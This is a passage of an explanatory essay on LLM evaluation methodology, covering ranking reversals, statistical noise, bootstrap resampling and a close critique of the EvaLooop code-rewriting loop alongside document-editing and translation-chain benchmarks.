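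A few reversals can matter in practice if they change which model ranks first. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, tested 11 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison. They compared the models' rankings on English data before and after a language model paraphrased, shortened, lengthened or translated the texts. NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth, and F2LLM-v2-4B rose from second to first. NV-Embed-v2's fall accounts for only three of the 55 pairs, or 5%, yet it changes which model a user should pick. Evaluators can check for this by reporting whether the leader stays the same, how many of the top five remain there, and the reversal rate within that group.

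A sustained score depends partly on first-attempt accuracy, so rankings by the two measures will partly agree however the models perform after the first attempt. In EvaLooop's ASL, for example, a task that the model fails on the first attempt contributes zero.

Suppose, as in the previous section, that the sustained score is accuracy times retention and that the two factors are unrelated. If both vary equally across models in proportional terms, and their logarithms are normally distributed, the sustained score reverses only 25% of the pairs in the accuracy ranking. If accuracy varies three times as much as retention, it reverses about 10%. A low reversal rate for a sustained score therefore doesn't show that retention is related to accuracy. The random baseline of 50% applies only to scores without a common component. To test whether more accurate models are also better at keeping their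 successes, a study has to compare accuracy with retention.

Retention has a related problem if evaluators calculate it from the same first run as accuracy. A model that happens to solve several fragile tasks in that run gets a higher accuracy, but it will probably fail some of them later, which lowers its retention. Luck therefore moves the two scores in opposite directions and creates reversals. Evaluators can avoid this by taking the accuracy ranking from a separate run.

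### How many reversals noise produces

Even if nothing about the models changes, two measurements of the same score can rank them differently. Suppose that one model's true accuracy is two points higher than another's, and that the standard error of the measured difference is three points. A single measurement then puts the better model ahead with a probability of about 75%. Two independent measurements disagree if one gets the order right and the other gets it wrong, in either sequence:

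2 × 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 38%

The figure is 50% for equally good models, 27% for models three points apart, and about 4% for models six points apart.

Averaging these probabilities over all pairs gives the reversal rate expected from noise. If five models are spaced one point apart in accuracy, and each difference has a standard error of three points, two measurements of accuracy will disagree on about 37% of the pairs. If the models are spaced five points apart, they will disagree on about 4%. With one-point spacing, noise alone would on average produce more reversals than either example in the table of five models.

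Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured this noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a simple rule of thumb for benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. With one answer per task, the standard error of the difference between two models of similar accuracy is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is their accuracy and N is the number of tasks. For models at 82% and 78% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, this gives four points, as large as the gap itself. Two independent measurements would disagree about which model is better roughly 27% of the time.

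#### Why using the same tasks changes the figure

Wang divides total noise into prediction noise and data noise, whose variances add up to the total variance. Prediction noise arises because a model can give different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because another equally good set of benchmark questions would have given different scores.

Testing both models on the same tasks gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Models of similar accuracy tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the prediction noise. Wang illustrates both effects with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models at about 50% accuracy. The last column of the table below adds the chance that a second measurement, with new tasks, would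 disagree with the first when the true gap is two points.

| Design | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level | Chance of disagreement on a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each model | 6 points | 11 points | 47% |
| Different tasks, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points | 43% |
| Same tasks for both models | 4 points | 8 points | 43% |
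| Same tasks, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points | 4–27% |

The 38% chance of disagreement also changes if the second measurement reuses the tasks from the first, because the data noise is then identical both times and cannot make the two measurements disagree. The chance falls to about 33% if data noise makes up a fifth of the total variance, to 26% if it makes up half, and to zero if the models always give the same answers.

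This doesn't make the ranking more reliable for other tasks. In one of Wang's examples, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. If both are deterministic, B will lead on every rerun. But with another set of 100 questions, A's score would typically shift by about five, so a two-question lead is poor evidence that B is better.

Whether prediction noise or data noise is larger depends on the settings. Prediction noise was larger in most of the cases Wang studied, but on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, data noise was larger at a low sampling temperature. Fang and colleagues ran their main loop experiments with random sampling turned off, so rerunning them would reveal almost none of the uncertainty about the ranking. The size of the noise remains uncertain for some benchmarks because Wang did not correct for groups of related questions, which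 can make the true error larger.

### Remedies

#### A test-retest baseline

The most direct check is to measure accuracy twice, rank the models each time, and compute rank deviation and the reversal rate between the two rankings. If the two accuracy rankings disagree on 12% of pairs, a 14% disagreement between accuracy and stability is little evidence of a real difference. Ideally, evaluators should also measure stability twice, since that score has its own noise and often comes from a different number of runs. Subtracting the 12% from the 14% does not give the rate of real reversals, because noise can also undo a real reversal.

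Correlations between scores can be corrected for random error using a known method. In classical test theory, which Jo and Wilson describe as the implicit basis of most AI benchmarks, an observed score is a true score plus random error. If two measurements of accuracy correlate at 0.9 and two measurements of stability correlate at 0.8, random error limits the expected correlation between accuracy and stability to √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85, even if the true scores correlate perfectly. This limit assumes that the errors in the accuracy and stability scores are unrelated, which is false if both scores use the same run.

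Running the same tasks more times is no substitute for adding tasks. Frank and Afli ran each experiment three times with different random seeds, but averaged the runs before testing for significance because runs on the same dataset aren't independent. Their three runs on 19 datasets therefore counted as 19 observations, not 57.

#### Resampling the tasks

A bootstrap estimates how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. The evaluator draws 164 tasks at random from a benchmark of 164, allowing repeats, then recalculates both scores for every model, ranks the models again and records the mean deviation and the reversal rate. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the two measures vary. Each draw has to use the same tasks for all models and both scores, so that differences between them don't come from differences in the tasks drawn.

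Wang shows how much the method of comparison matters by testing two versions of a model, which started from the same point in training, on 500 software repair tasks. Resampling the tasks separately for each version showed no meaningful difference between them. Resampling the same tasks for both gave a difference of 1.7 standard errors, and averaging the results over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5.

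If the benchmark contains several wordings of each task, they should be resampled together. Jo and Wilson do this with a clustered bootstrap, in which each task is a cluster and its reworded versions are observations within it. If the wordings were resampled separately, ten versions of one question would count as ten separate questions, and the confidence intervals would be too narrow.

The bootstrap can also mislead, because each resample adds noise to the noise already in the original results. When many models have similar scores, the resampled rankings therefore tend to disagree more than the original ones did. The spread of the resampled reversal rates is useful, but their average is not a better estimate of the true rate than the one originally observed.

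#### Intervals for ranks

The same resamples give an interval for each model's rank. If a model ranks between third and ninth in 95% of them, calling it "fifth" suggests more precision than the data support. We can also get an interval by counting significant differences between models. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

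If five models are spaced one point apart and the difference between any two has a standard error of three points, no two differ by the 5.9 points needed for significance at the 5% level, so each model could rank anywhere from first to fifth. If they are spaced five points apart, only neighbours are too close to differ significantly, so the middle model could rank anywhere from second to fourth. With many models, evaluators also have to correct for the number of comparisons, because one in 20 tests between equally good models will look significant by chance.

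An error bar on each model's own score cannot, in general, show how noisy the difference between two models' scores is. Wang gives the example of two models that answer almost identically but differ a lot from a third. The difference between the first two is then much less noisy than the difference between either of them and the third, and one error bar per model cannot show both.

#### Reversals beyond a margin

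Evaluators can also ignore reversals between nearly tied models. They choose a margin in advance and count a reversal only if one model leads by at least that much in the first ranking and trails by at least that much in the second.

A margin of two points leaves only six of the 12 reversals in the results of Alzahrani and colleagues. All six involve Yi-6b, which lost 8.3 points when the options were shuffled, or Llama2-13b-chat, which gained 6.0. The reordering therefore comes mostly from two models with unusually large changes. Two points is still a small margin, because the experiment used only about 300 questions, for which the rule of thumb gives a standard error of almost three points. The two scores may also need separate margins if they have different scales.

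#### Flip risk for near-tied systems

A reversal rate depends on which models a study includes. Someone choosing between two closely ranked models may prefer to know how likely a given lead is to survive. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this with the risk of ranking flip, the probability that two systems change order after a perturbation that should not matter.

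They also define a version for a fixed gap d, which doesn't require a particular pair of systems. If δ is the change in score that a perturbation causes, and δ′ is a second, independent draw from the same set of observed changes, then:

flip risk = probability that δ′ − δ > d

The first system leads by d, so the order flips if the second gains more than d relative to it.

Agarwal and colleagues applied this to programs that score how well a caption describes an image. For a gap of 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, CLIPScore, a widely used program, had a flip risk of 36% when they moved the main object to another part of the image, 28% when they turned the image upside down and 18% when they rotated it slightly. A language model acting as judge had a flip risk of 23% when they moved the object.

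They recommend calculating the risk for several gaps, since it should fall as the gap grows. But they report that the risk often exceeds 70% for a gap of 0.3 points, which is impossible under their formula. The difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is as likely to be negative as positive, so the risk cannot exceed 50%.

The fixed-gap version also tends to overstate how easily leaderboard rankings reverse. It samples the change for a single image, but a leaderboard compares averages over hundreds or thousands of tasks, where many individual changes cancel out. It also treats the two systems' changes as independent, although a perturbation that makes a task harder will often hurt both. To adapt the measure to language models, evaluators would need to resample whole sets of tasks, test both models under the same perturbations, and count how often their average scores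 change order.

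## An experiment with 96 models that rewrite their own code and descriptions

EvaLooop compares the single-attempt accuracy of 96 language models with their performance in a loop where they repeatedly rewrite their own code and descriptions. The models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Fang and colleagues concluded that programming skill "does not correlate with sustained robustness", but their figures show a strong correlation between the two measures across all 96 models and almost none among the best 12.

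### The loop

Each loop begins with a short description of a Python function and one sample test. The model writes the function, and a much larger set of tests checks it. If the code passes, the evaluators ask the model to summarise it in one sentence that starts with "write a python function to". This sentence replaces the description in the next round. The loop ends when the code fails a test or after ten rounds. The first round uses the original description, so a model that completes all ten has worked from nine of its own descriptions.

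The tasks come from MBPP Plus, a collection of basic Python exercises. EvalPlus, the project that maintains it, cut it from 399 tasks to 378 in April 2024 by removing broken ones. The EvaLooop results fit the shorter version, since the smallest and largest drops in accuracy over ten rounds, 2.65 and 47.62 percentage points, correspond to 10 and 180 tasks out of 378.

Fang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. They had compared this with random sampling on 13 models, averaging five runs, and the models lasted an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling.

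The function o3-mini wrote to check for consecutive integers lost its condition about duplicates. The fifth-round code accepted lists such as [1, 2, 2, 3], which the first version had rejected. The sample test was still in the prompt, but the test's list, [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], has no duplicates, so it did not show that the condition was missing.

### How ASL rewards later rounds

The score, Average Sustainable Loops, is

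ASL = Σ (nᵢ × i² × sᵢ) / (M × T), with i running from 1 to M.

M is the maximum number of rounds (10), T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of tasks on which the model lasts exactly i rounds, and sᵢ is the average similarity between successive descriptions for those tasks.

If we ignore similarity, a task that lasts all ten rounds counts as 10 in the average, one that lasts nine counts as 8.1, one that lasts five counts as 2.5 and one that lasts a single round counts as 0.1, so ASL is not an average number of loops, despite its name. A task failed at the first attempt counts as 0, so ASL cannot exceed ten times pass@1.

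Fang and colleagues justified the squared weight with an early test of 17 models. With a linear weight, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct tied with GPT-4.1 for fifth place, behind four other OpenAI models. With the squared weight, the Qwen model came second, which they thought better reflected its steady performance in later rounds. Their preference is reasonable, but it means a model's rank can depend on how much the evaluator values the last few rounds.

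The similarity factor matters much less. It equals 1 for every round except the last one before a failure. For that round, GPT-4 Turbo compares the last successful description and its code with the next description and its faulty code, and gives a score from 0 to 1. This score can therefore lower a five-round task's contribution only from 2.5 to 2.0. Adding the factor appears to have changed the ASL of OpenAI's nine models by no more than 0.003. Three software engineering experts later reviewed 100 of GPT-4 Turbo's scores and agreed with 92%.

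Oddly, the factor also gives a slightly higher ASL to a model that collapses suddenly than to one that drifts away gradually. High similarity raises ASL, and Fang and colleagues interpret high similarity before a failure as a sign of sudden collapse, because the model failed even though its description had barely changed.

ASL differs from two earlier measures that also send a model back and forth between code and language. IdentityChain, by Min and colleagues, compares the outputs of successive programs, including their error messages, and scores a model higher when they match. On one MBPP Plus task, a model had to find the unique element in a sorted list, and it twice wrote a search that wrongly assumed there could be only one. IdentityChain would count the two programs as consistent, while EvaLooop gives the task zero because the first program fails. Round-trip correctness, by Allamanis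 and colleagues, makes a single trip and checks whether the meaning survives. It needs no human annotations, so evaluators can use it in areas of software that have no benchmark, but one trip cannot show how much more meaning is lost over repeated trips.

### How far the models moved

Of the 96 models, 88 rank differently by ASL than by pass@1. The average change is 6.9 places, and 27.1% of the 96 models move ten places or more.

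| Model | Rank by pass@1 | Rank by ASL |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1 | 9 |
| o1 | 2 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 24 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 32 | 57 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E-Instruct | 36 | 65 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 37 | 25 |
| OpenCoder-8B-Instruct | 47 | 35 |
| GLM-4-32B-0414 | 65 | 91 |

The falls in rank were larger than the rises. Fifty-six models rose, by an average of 5.9 places and a maximum of 12, while 32 fell, by an average of 10.3 places and a maximum of 29. Many models therefore rose because a minority did badly in the loop and dropped below them.

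Fang and colleagues also tested 16 models on a loop made only of translations. Each model translated working Python programs into PHP, then Ruby, JavaScript, Perl and back into Python, with tests after every step. Accuracy fell by 32.00 to 54.13 points over the five translations. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had the highest ASL, 2.89 out of 5, followed by o3-mini with 2.83. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the lowest, 1.29. In an early version of this experiment, GPT-4.1 started behind o4-mini, o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini but finished first. When the researchers tested each language separately instead of stopping at the first failure, final pass rates were somewhat higher, so some faulty programs became correct again.

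### A strong correlation overall, but not at the top

The number of models that changed rank is a poor measure of how different two rankings are. If the first of 96 models dropped to last place and the others stayed in the same order, every model would have a new rank, but only 95 of the 4,560 pairs of models (2%) would have changed order.

In the EvaLooop ranking, 436 pairs of models (9.6%) changed order, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.81. The Spearman correlation is 0.947. These values are inconsistent with a claim of no correlation. The data do support the weaker claim, which Fang and colleagues make elsewhere, that high initial performance does not guarantee stability.

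They also argue that the wide range of ASL scores, from 1.107 to 7.786, confirms that robustness is independent of initial skill, but this doesn't follow because ASL includes first-attempt accuracy. The scores would vary widely among models of very different skill even if they all kept the same share of their correct programs.

The same 12 models lead on both pass@1 and ASL, but 35 of the 66 pairs among them (53%) change order between the two measures. These models move 4.3 places on average, slightly more than the 4.0 we would expect if their order by ASL were random. Pass@1 therefore identified the top 12 but was not useful for predicting which of them would last longest in the loop.

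Part of the reason is that the 12 models' accuracies span only roughly five points. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two such models on 378 tasks has a standard error of about two points. If the models were evenly spaced, two independent measurements of accuracy would order about 30% of pairs differently. The observed 53% is well above this, so sampling error probably does not explain all of the reordering.

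### Thirteen models and a rough measure of retention

Because ASL is a sustained score, its correlation with pass@1 is weak evidence about retention. Fang and colleagues do not report retention, but they list pass@1 and ASL for 13 models. Dividing ASL by its maximum, ten times pass@1, gives a rough substitute. The last two columns of the table show this calculation, which is not in their paper.

| Model | pass@1 | ASL | Share of maximum ASL | Rank by share |
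|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.8% | 7.317 | 89.4% | 10 |
| o3-mini | 81.5% | 7.456 | 91.5% | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 78.9% | 7.689 | 97.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 76.9% | 7.070 | 91.9% | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.7% | 7.355 | 95.9% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 7.039 | 91.8% | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 76.2% | 7.253 | 95.2% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct | 71.3% | 6.377 | 89.4% | 11 |
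| OpenCoder-8B-Instruct | 70.3% | 6.490 | 92.3% | 4 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat | 69.8% | 6.340 | 90.8% | 8 |
| deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 | 64.6% | 5.423 | 83.9% | 12 |
| Codestral-22B-v0.1 | 60.7% | 5.443 | 89.7% | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.6% | 2.640 | 45.1% | 13 |

Pass@1 and ASL rank these models similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91. Nine of the 77 pairs that are not tied on pass@1 change order under ASL. All nine are among the 24 pairs whose pass@1 accuracies differ by at most 5.1 points. The other 53 pairs, which have larger gaps, all keep their order.

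The correlation between pass@1 and the share of maximum ASL is only 0.48. o4-mini has the highest pass@1 but ranks tenth by share of maximum ASL, almost level with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct, whose pass@1 is ten points lower. If each model lost a constant share of its remaining correct programs per round, that share would be about 0.4% for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, about 1.8% for o4-mini and about 13% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

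With 13 models, a correlation of 0.48 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.8. It also depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes last on both measures. Without that model, the correlation falls to 0.34. Small inconsistencies in the published figures also affect the results. The ranking of 96 models lists an ASL of 6.410 for CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, which would lower the correlation to 0.42 and add a tenth reversal. The same ranking puts a few of the 13 models in a different order on pass@1. If we take both the pass@1 and ASL orders from that ranking, seven of the 78 pairs reverse.

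A more accurate model may also have a lower share because it solved harder tasks, which are easier to lose later. This cannot easily explain why Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 overtook o4-mini on ASL itself, because the extra tasks o4-mini solved could only add to its ASL, even if it lost them in the second round. Qwen3 solved about 11 fewer tasks, so o4-mini must have lost more of the easier tasks as well, unless the two models solved very different tasks.

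### Other prompts and temperatures

Fang and colleagues reran the same 13 models with five other summarising prompts and four higher sampling temperatures to test whether the ASL ranking depends on these settings. The original ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.951 with the average ranking across prompts and 0.974 with the average across temperatures. They took these correlations as evidence that the framework is reliable.

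Averaging hides how much a single prompt can change the ranking. OpenCoder-8B-Instruct scored 6.49 with the original prompt and 2.91 with a simplified one, which dropped it from eighth place to twelfth. Deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 fell from 5.42 to 2.43 when the evaluators laid out the summarising prompt under explicit labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 2.64 to 5.19 when they made the prompt wordier. None of the top seven models' scores moved by more than about a quarter of a point under any prompt.

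Ranking by ASL instead of pass@1 reverses the order of nine of the 78 pairs. Switching to another summarising prompt can reverse as many, with a range of two to nine and an average of 6.4. Raising the temperature reverses four to six.

Some of the nine reversals disappeared in most of the nine alternative settings. In the original experiment, GPT-4.1 overtook o4-mini on ASL despite trailing by 5.1 points on accuracy, the widest gap of any reversed pair, but o4-mini was ahead on ASL in six of the nine alternatives. Codestral-22B-v0.1 overtook deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 despite trailing by 3.9 points on accuracy, and that reversal also disappeared in six of the nine.

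Only three of the nine reversals hold in every setting. One is between GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, whose accuracies are only 0.2 points apart. In the other two, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 overtakes o3-mini and o4-mini. o4-mini also had a higher pass@1 than Qwen3 under all four versions of the original task prompt that Fang and colleagues tried. So for these 378 tasks, o4-mini seems to be better at a single attempt and Qwen3 better at staying correct in the loop.

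It is less certain whether this would hold for other tasks. The published ranking has no confidence intervals. Wang's rule, adapted to a score out of ten, gives a standard error of about 0.2 for the difference in ASL between two leading models, so a difference must be about 0.4 to be significant at the 5% level. Qwen3 leads o4-mini by 0.37, just short of that. The top 12 models are all within 0.53 of each other, and many neighbours in the ranking are less than 0.1 apart.

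Some models' scores also changed between versions of the experiment. OpenCoder-8B-Instruct's ASL rose from 5.15 in an early version to 6.49 in the ranking of 96, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 3.82 to 2.64. The similarity factor can only lower a score, so something else in the set-up must have raised OpenCoder's by more than a point.

### Attacks from outside the loop

Fang and colleagues designed the loop as an alternative to adversarial attacks, in which an evaluator changes the prompt to try to make the model fail. They tested three such changes on the 13 models: putting the whole prompt in capital letters, reorganising it under labels such as "Task" and "Test Case", and padding it with unnecessary instructions.

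Ten of the 13 models never lost more than 2.4 points, and Codestral-22B-v0.1 gained 9.9 points when the prompt had labels. The other three had different weaknesses:

| Model | Original | Capitals | Labels | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5 | 64.6% | 29.1% | 1.1% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 76.2% | 75.9% | 75.1% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.6% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 36.0% |

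Either of the first two models could rank as more robust, depending on whether the evaluator chose labels or padding. Fang and colleagues consider this a bias of adversarial testing, and argue that the loop avoids it because the model generates every input after the first.

The evaluator still chooses the summarising prompt, and that choice can also favour some models. Explicit labels reduced deepseek-coder-7b-instruct-v1.5's performance to almost nothing when it wrote code from the original task, and they cut its ASL by more than half when they appeared in the summarising prompt. The disagreement between attacks may also reflect real differences between the models, which a single robustness score would hide. For example, someone whose prompts contain a lot of boilerplate has good reason to care about padding but little reason to care about capital letters.

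### A length limit that may penalise reasoning models

Each model could produce at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) when writing code or a description. Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer. If those steps count towards the limit, a reasoning model can reach it before answering.

Several reasoning models ranked far below closely related models that answer directly:

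| Reasoning model | Rank by pass@1 | Rank by ASL | Direct counterpart | Rank by pass@1 | Rank by ASL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68 | 77 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | 8 | 2 |
| Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning | 87 | 83 | Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct | 31 | 36 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 90 | 90 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 59 | 52 |

A model with 235 billion parameters ranked 60 places below its sibling on basic Python exercises, which probably overstates the difference in their ability. The length limit is a likely explanation, although differences in training may also contribute. OpenAI's reasoning models ranked near the top, so the limit either did not cover their hidden reasoning or rarely affected it.

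If the limit did cut off some models, those that ran out of space in the first round would be near the bottom of both rankings, making accuracy and ASL look more closely related than they are. Other models may have had just enough space to answer the original question but run out on a longer description of their own, which would look like instability. This could have contributed to the falls of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (17 places) and Phi-4-reasoning (12 places). Counting the outputs that reached the limit in each round would show whether this happened.

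### Older models and more realistic work

The ranking ranges from much older models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo to models from the summer of 2025. Fang and colleagues later analysed failures by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did not add them to the 96. Including the older, weaker models makes the overall ranking look more stable. A list of current models would probably have a narrower range of accuracies on these short exercises, and might look more like the top 12 than the full 96.

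Fang and colleagues recommend choosing models for agent systems by ASL rather than pass@1, and support this by comparing the ASL ranking with a leaderboard for SWE-bench, in which models repair real software projects using only a command line. Across the 15 models on both lists, the Spearman correlation was 0.586, and Claude Opus 4 ranked first on both. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.85. Fang and colleagues don't report how well pass@1 predicts the SWE-bench ranking for the same models, so the comparison doesn't show whether ASL is a better guide than pass@1.

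### Bad descriptions or bad code

A loop can fail because the model describes its working code badly, or because it describes the code well and then writes a faulty program from that description. Fang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort 5,487 failures from rounds two to ten. It classified 3,438 (62.7%) as generation failures, in which the description still specified the right function but the new code was wrong. It classified the remaining 2,049 (37.3%) as summarisation failures, such as when o3-mini lost the condition about duplicates.

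If this classification is right, most failures in the loop happened because models failed to implement a valid description, not because information had gradually disappeared. They might fail in much the same way when a person rewords a task, so EvaLooop seems to measure sensitivity to wording as well as the accumulation of errors. However, the 92% agreement between human experts and the AI judge was on similarity scores, so it does not confirm GPT-5.2's classification of failures.

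Changes can still build up in a description that remains valid. To study them, Fang and colleagues took tasks that at least five of 27 closed models had failed after the first round. For each, they chose the description most similar to the original, then removed by hand any whose meaning had changed. This left 46 descriptions:

- Nineteen had picked up unnecessary instructions about method. One original task asked for the largest sum, while the new description required a particular technique, Kadane's algorithm.
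- Seventeen used more formal or mathematical language.
- Ten had lost a useful hint or turned a condition around. In one, the words "using regex" had disappeared, and models then wrote code that looked directly at the first character of a string, which fails if the string is empty.

Fang and colleagues gave the original and new descriptions to 30 strong models. On the worst task, 28 models solved the original and only 10 solved the new version. On another, eight models that had solved the original failed the new version, but six that had failed the original solved the new one, so the total fell only from 23 to 21. These tasks overstate the typical effect of rewording because Fang and colleagues selected them for having caused failures. But they show that a description can stay accurate and still become harder to follow after a model has rewritten it several times.

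## Other tests in which errors can accumulate

EvaLooop uses only short Python functions. Other researchers have had models edit documents, translate texts back and forth, keep running totals and carry out long projects. Scores fall in all of these tests as the tasks get longer, but the reasons can differ.

A longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake, and if the mistakes are independent, the constant-retention formula applies. Earlier mistakes may also mislead the model and make later ones more likely. Information may also disappear from the text passed between rounds, as the condition about duplicates did in o3-mini's loop, and even a perfect model could not recover it. Long tasks may also contain harder steps, in which case scores would fall even if no errors accumulated. How well early scores predict later ones therefore depends on the cause of the decline, since a first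 attempt gives some idea of a model's basic error rate but doesn't show how the model reacts to its own mistakes.

### Editing documents and undoing the edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them make an edit and then undo it. In one task, the model splits an accounting ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A program compares the result with the original ledger. The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each test chained ten of these edit-and-undo pairs, or 20 edits.

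On average, the models had lost about half of the documents' content by the end. The table shows some of the scores, where 100 means the document is intact.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips | First rank | Last rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 91.7 | 59.3 | 6 | 8 |
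| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 7 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4 | 35.5 | 15 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0 | 35.8 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 30.3 | 10.0 | 19 | 19 |

Laban and colleagues conclude that early performance does not always predict later performance, but their introduction omits "always". Their full table supports only the claim with "always". Between the first and last round trips, 10 of the 171 pairs of models (5.8%) change order, and models move 1.05 places on average. The paper does not report these two figures, but they can be calculated from its scores. GPT 5 moves furthest, by three places.

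The early order also changed little among the leading models. The top nine after one round trip were within six points of each other, and only five of their 36 pairs (14%) later changed order. The models in each of those five pairs had started less than a point apart. EvaLooop's top 12 models had a similar spread, but more than half of their pairs changed order.

A likely reason is that EvaLooop's first ranking uses pass@1, measured before any transformation. In the document test, every model starts with a perfect document, so its sustained score equals its retention. The score after one round trip therefore already measures retention, and it predicts retention over ten round trips fairly well.

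A small early difference between models can still grow large. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were 0.4 points apart after one round trip and almost 16 points apart after ten. GPT 5 lost 8.5% of the content in its first round trip, then between 11% and 12% of what remained in each of the next two. Kimi K2.5 lost 8.9% in its first, then 5.5% and 3.6% of what remained in the next two.

These averages also make the decline look smoother than it was. Most of the loss came from single round trips that lowered a document's score by at least ten points, while other round trips barely changed it. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 96% of GPT 4o's had included at least one such drop.

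#### New edits and repeated edits

If GPT 5.4 had kept losing content at its first-round rate, it would have finished at about 56 instead of 71.5. A further experiment by Laban and colleagues helps to explain the gap. Four GPT models each worked through varied edits, as in the main test, and separately repeated one edit and its reversal ten times. GPT 5.4 fell from 94.7 to 66.9 with varied edits, but only from 94.0 to 87.1 with one repeated edit. The other three models also finished 18 to 23 points higher when they repeated one edit.

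So the errors were not independent events with a fixed probability in each round. An edit seems to cause most of its damage the first time and leave the document in a form that the model can convert back and forth more safely. The main test also repeated some edits, because most document sets had fewer than ten edits. Runs of 100 edits, which repeated them many more times, still lowered GPT 5.4's score to 58.7, but the ranking of the four models did not change.

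Every edit took place in a new session, so the decline cannot be explained by models seeing their earlier mistakes in the conversation. They did see the damaged document, however, and the test cannot separate new errors from the effects of old damage, or errors made during an edit from errors made while undoing it. A model could also get a high score by doing only part of an edit, since a partial edit is easier to undo. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 check more than 12,000 edits, it judged that models had attempted 94% of them at least in part but had left 17% incomplete.

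Python was the only field in which most models (17 of 19) kept at least 98% of the content. In this test the model works from the whole program, while in EvaLooop it has to rebuild the program from one sentence. The contrast suggests that EvaLooop's results depend a good deal on the short description between rounds and may not apply to ordinary code editing.

### Translating back and forth

Translation chains show more directly how information gets lost. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story began with a lorry driver who was fined because slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After 100 round trips through Thai, Llama's version was about a small car that received compensation after hitting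 a rock.

Another model measured such changes by splitting each text into separate claims and checking them against the original. Llama's factual accuracy declined more slowly than Mistral's in all 18 combinations of language and text collection. But these are 18 comparisons of the same two models, so they cannot show how well an early ranking of many models would predict a late one.

For both models, accuracy fell between 2.5 and 5.4 times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. A model's decline in a chain therefore depends heavily on how well it handles the intermediate form, which a test in English alone would not measure.

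They also built chains that mixed several models and languages. In three versions, factual accuracy had fallen to 5–8% by the tenth round and to 4% in all three by the hundredth. This is the reverse of the ceiling effect, since accuracy becomes so low that late scores can no longer separate one system from another. An evaluator who reports only the final round may miss earlier differences.

Information loss can stop after a few rounds. When Mohamed and colleagues reduced the randomness of sampling almost to zero, Llama lost a little accuracy in the first two translations into French and back, then stayed stable. At the highest randomness setting, its accuracy continued to fall. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar behaviour, in which some chains settle on one text and others alternate between a few close variants. Once a model reproduces its own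 input, further rounds add no information about its stability.

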